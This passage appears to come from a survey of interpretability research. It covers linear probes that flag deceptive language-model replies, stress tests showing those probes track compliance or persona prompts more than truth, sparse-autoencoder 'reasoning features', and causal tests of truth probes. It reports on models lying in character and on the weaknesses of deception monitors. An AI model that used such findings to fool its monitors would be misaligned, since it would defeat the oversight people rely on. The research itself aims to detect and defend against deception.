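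The probe's AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.999 on the four test sets. With the alarm threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies exceeded it, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies. Results at this threshold were sensitive to the choice of layer, though. A probe two layers later caught almost none of the deception about insider trading, although it still distinguished deceptive from honest replies fairly well.

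Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found spurious correlations. The probe often flagged honest replies when the scenario was related to deception. In one scenario, an employee admits to a manager that they exaggerated their role in a project, and the probe gave this confession a higher deception score than nearly any ordinary chat reply. The researchers consider probes promising for monitoring but not yet reliable enough as a defence against deception.

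### Answers in character

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, tested this probe and others in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had language models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Harry Potter wizard. The system prompt describes the character but does not tell the model how to answer. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the models say it was not when acting as ordinary assistants, but say it was when playing a conspiracy theorist.

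The team kept only questions that all three of its models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character. This left 1,486 questions with two answers from each model, or 8,916 answers, which the first author checked by hand. The team counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant. It chose this definition because a user sees the same false claim whatever the reason for it, though one could object that an actor who speaks a false line is not lying.

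In these data, every true answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt, so a probe that detects only the prompt could get a perfect score. A second version of the data, called the shared-persona prefill, prevents this by putting both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. The only change is the prompt before the true answers, so if a probe does worse on this version, the new prompt must have affected the representations of those answers.

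Some probes did much worse. The AUROC of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44 in Llama 3.3. Another probe reads the model's representation after it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", and its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

### Separating truth from what usually accompanies it

A true answer is out of character for a flat-earther. It is less likely than the false one, disagrees with the character's beliefs and does not comply with the system prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these three possible confounders:

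- **Likelihood:** The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, it gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so the right answer does not break any instruction.
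- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which follows it. Other prompts demand round brackets, so the probe cannot rely on the shape of the brackets.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3, where a higher score means that the probe more often ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones:

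| Probe's training data | Original persona data | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements without a chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
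| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. A probe that ignored both truth and compliance would score about 0.5, so these probes must respond strongly to compliance or to something that accompanies it. The remaining probe, trained on a single question about deception, isn't a success either, because it ranked answers the wrong way round on the original persona data and in the test with Nora.

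The probe with the largest training set in the comparison, 129,776 replies that repeat or contradict the prompt, still scored only 0.03 on the compliance test.

### Training on cases where truth and compliance conflict

The new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training data consists of affirmative statements and another third of negated ones. In the rest, the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. For example, it might instruct the model to always answer "No" before the question "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?". The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and label "Yes" as honest because it is correct. The models assigned more than 99 per cent probability to the wrong answer, so the correct answer is unlikely as well as contrary to the instruction.

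This breaks a correlation in the probe's training data, just as negated statements do. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation encodes truth and the second encodes compliance. In the ordinary examples, true answers are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). The new examples are true answers at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). Any weight on compliance would now bring some examples closer to the boundary, so the maximum-margin probe uses only truth. Adding a male nurse near the boundary had the same effect in the earlier example of surgeons and nurses.

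The best comparison is with the probe trained on chat-format statements without these conflicting examples. Adding the examples appears to have raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 on the shared-persona data and from 0.11 to 1.00 on the compliance test. The comparison is imperfect because the new probe's training data also include an extra topic, chemical symbols.

The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, since the team designed the training data with these confounders in mind. The persona results are stronger evidence because the training data contained no characters. The probe's average AUROC was at least 0.90 on both versions of the persona data in all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.89 for the wizard in Llama 3.3 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt.

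The method cannot rule out confounders that nobody has listed. If another feature matches the truth in all the training examples, including the new ones, the probe may still rely on it. Editing reviews to flip their labels has a similar limitation, because the edits break only the correlations they happen to affect. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.17 on the shared-persona data, so something else must have caused its low score. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more confounders exist and that their own probe might fail because of them.

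A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful monitor, because the team calculated it separately for each character and averaged the results. If one character's prompt raised the deception scores of all answers equally, the AUROC would not change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag more honest answers. Each conversation also had only one question, whereas models in actual use may drift into a character over a long conversation.

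### How many kinds of example a probe needs

Checkervarty's October 2026 study helps explain why a large training set may not be enough. It measured how quickly probes improve as developers add synthetic training conversations. The probes covered three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could lead to someone being harmed, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The study tested the probes for each property on four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction following, these included unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a document the user supplied.

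Four language models wrote the training data, and probes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 learned from 10 to 590 conversations at a time. Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where A(n) is the AUROC after n conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k controls its steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median value of m was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

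When the training data matched the kind of conversation in the test, the median m was only 7 to 11 for all three properties, so instruction following is no harder to learn within any one kind. But probes for it transferred less well between kinds. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. The order was the same with existing conversations instead of synthetic ones, but all three scores were lower (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59).

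Adding another kind to a probe's training data makes little difference if the probe transfers well between kinds, but a probe that transfers badly needs training data for every kind the monitor will encounter. When the prompts for the synthetic data defined instruction following only in general terms, 590 conversations gave an average AUROC of just 0.71.

Checkervarty recommends that developers list the kinds of conversation a property covers, generate examples of each, and measure how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. The study did not include truth probes, but their failures on negated statements and disobedient answers fit the same pattern. Like the confounder tests, the recommended check covers only what someone has thought to list.

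### Format or reasoning?

Researchers also use probes to test whether models represent different kinds of reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three collections, one meant to test deduction, one induction and one abduction (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

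Each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset, so the probe could have been detecting the dataset rather than the kind of reasoning. For instance, the abduction tasks offered two possible answers, while the others offered four. The researchers used regression to remove from each representation whatever they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

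This drop does not establish that the probe had detected format. Because the collection determines the kind of reasoning, removing everything linked to the collection also removes every difference between the average representations of the three kinds. A linear probe would then fail even if the model represented the kinds of reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have removed genuine information. Their result shows that the original 100 per cent is not evidence for separate representations of reasoning, but such representations may still exist.

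They also tried to change the model's reasoning by adding the difference between two averages to its representations. This corrected 40.0 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 31.7 per cent for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. A better experiment would use tasks that require different reasoning but share a format and vocabulary, as they recommend for future benchmarks.

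### Testing "reasoning features" with paraphrases

Instead of probes, some researchers look for reasoning with sparse autoencoders, one of the methods in the RAVEL comparison. A sparse autoencoder approximates each representation as h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activation. A common version is trained to minimise

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where the first term measures the error and the second keeps most activations at zero. Researchers often label a feature "reasoning" if it is more active in worked solutions than in other text.

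*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why such features may only detect typical words. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and λ is 0.5. The best activations are then found by reducing each component of h by 0.25 and setting any component smaller than 0.25 to zero. A word such as "wait", which occurs in many worked solutions, might add a component of 1 in a single direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text, so its contribution might have the same total length but be spread over 100 directions, with components of about 0.1 each. The autoencoder would keep 0.75 of the component for "wait" and lose nearly everything else.

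The team then tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active, counting even small effects.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, helped examine 248 of the remaining features. For each one, it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic wording.

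A feature that represents reasoning should be invariant to paraphrases that leave the reasoning intact, and the paraphrases test this directly. However, the search for counterexamples ran for up to ten rounds per feature. A few counterexamples are enough to disprove exact invariance, but they do not show how often a feature fails on ordinary text. The results also concern single features, and Ma and colleagues note that a model might spread reasoning across many features or encode it nonlinearly.

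### What a truth probe reads and what a model uses

Even a probe that detects truth reliably may respond to features that do not affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder to split its representations into 16,384 features.

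If w is the probe's direction, its score is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

The team ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each feature's activation would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

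The team then removed 16 features at a time from layer 20 and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's score moved:

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in probe score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of both lists | 12.1 | 5 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16 |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4 | 6 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6 | 40 |
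| Random | 0.8 | 0 |

Editing the features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as editing the features near the top of both lists, but changed only half as many answers. Removing 54 features from both lists raised the share of changed answers to 27 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers were not due to incoherent output.

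The title suggests a stronger conclusion than the results support. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model's answers do depend on that direction. Ranking features by alignment does badly partly because it ignores activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When the team took activation into account, removing the selected features changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what a model uses, but it does not show the same of the probe itself.

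The edits also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 features on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. All these results come from one layer of one model.

### Swapping cause and effect

A model can also give the wrong answer even when its representations contain enough information for the right one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used questions about invented worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each question about whether one thing causes another with a question that swaps cause and effect, which changes the correct answer but keeps most of the wording. They trained probes on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, then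 tested them on 80 questions where it does not.

The probes recovered the correct answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time in all eight models, while the models' own "Yes" or "No" was correct only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 26 per cent on the plain question but 99 per cent when given "A causes B" and "B causes A" as labelled options, so it could express the answer but often failed to do so with "Yes" or "No".

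Ding and Zhang also tested whether the same Qwen model uses the direction in which the representations of paired questions differ. They removed this direction in layer 27 for 30 pairs and compared the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions in each pair. The difference shrank by 96.3 per cent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. However, moving representations along the direction hardly changed the answers. The edit may have been incomplete, or the model may need other information as well.

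LEACE, which removes all linear information about the correct answer, reduced the difference between paired questions by only 21.6 per cent. The team's direction had a much larger effect, but this does not establish that the edit was selective, because part of the effect may come from other things that change within a pair, such as which event the question mentions first.

The researchers acknowledge that the direction in their main experiment is partly confounded with the format of the question. To address this, they wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. The probe and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's own answers were both correct on all of them. This result supports the claim that the probe can detect causal direction, but it does not reproduce the gap between the probe and the model's answers. When the researchers left two types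 of question out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8 per cent, while the model's answers remained correct.
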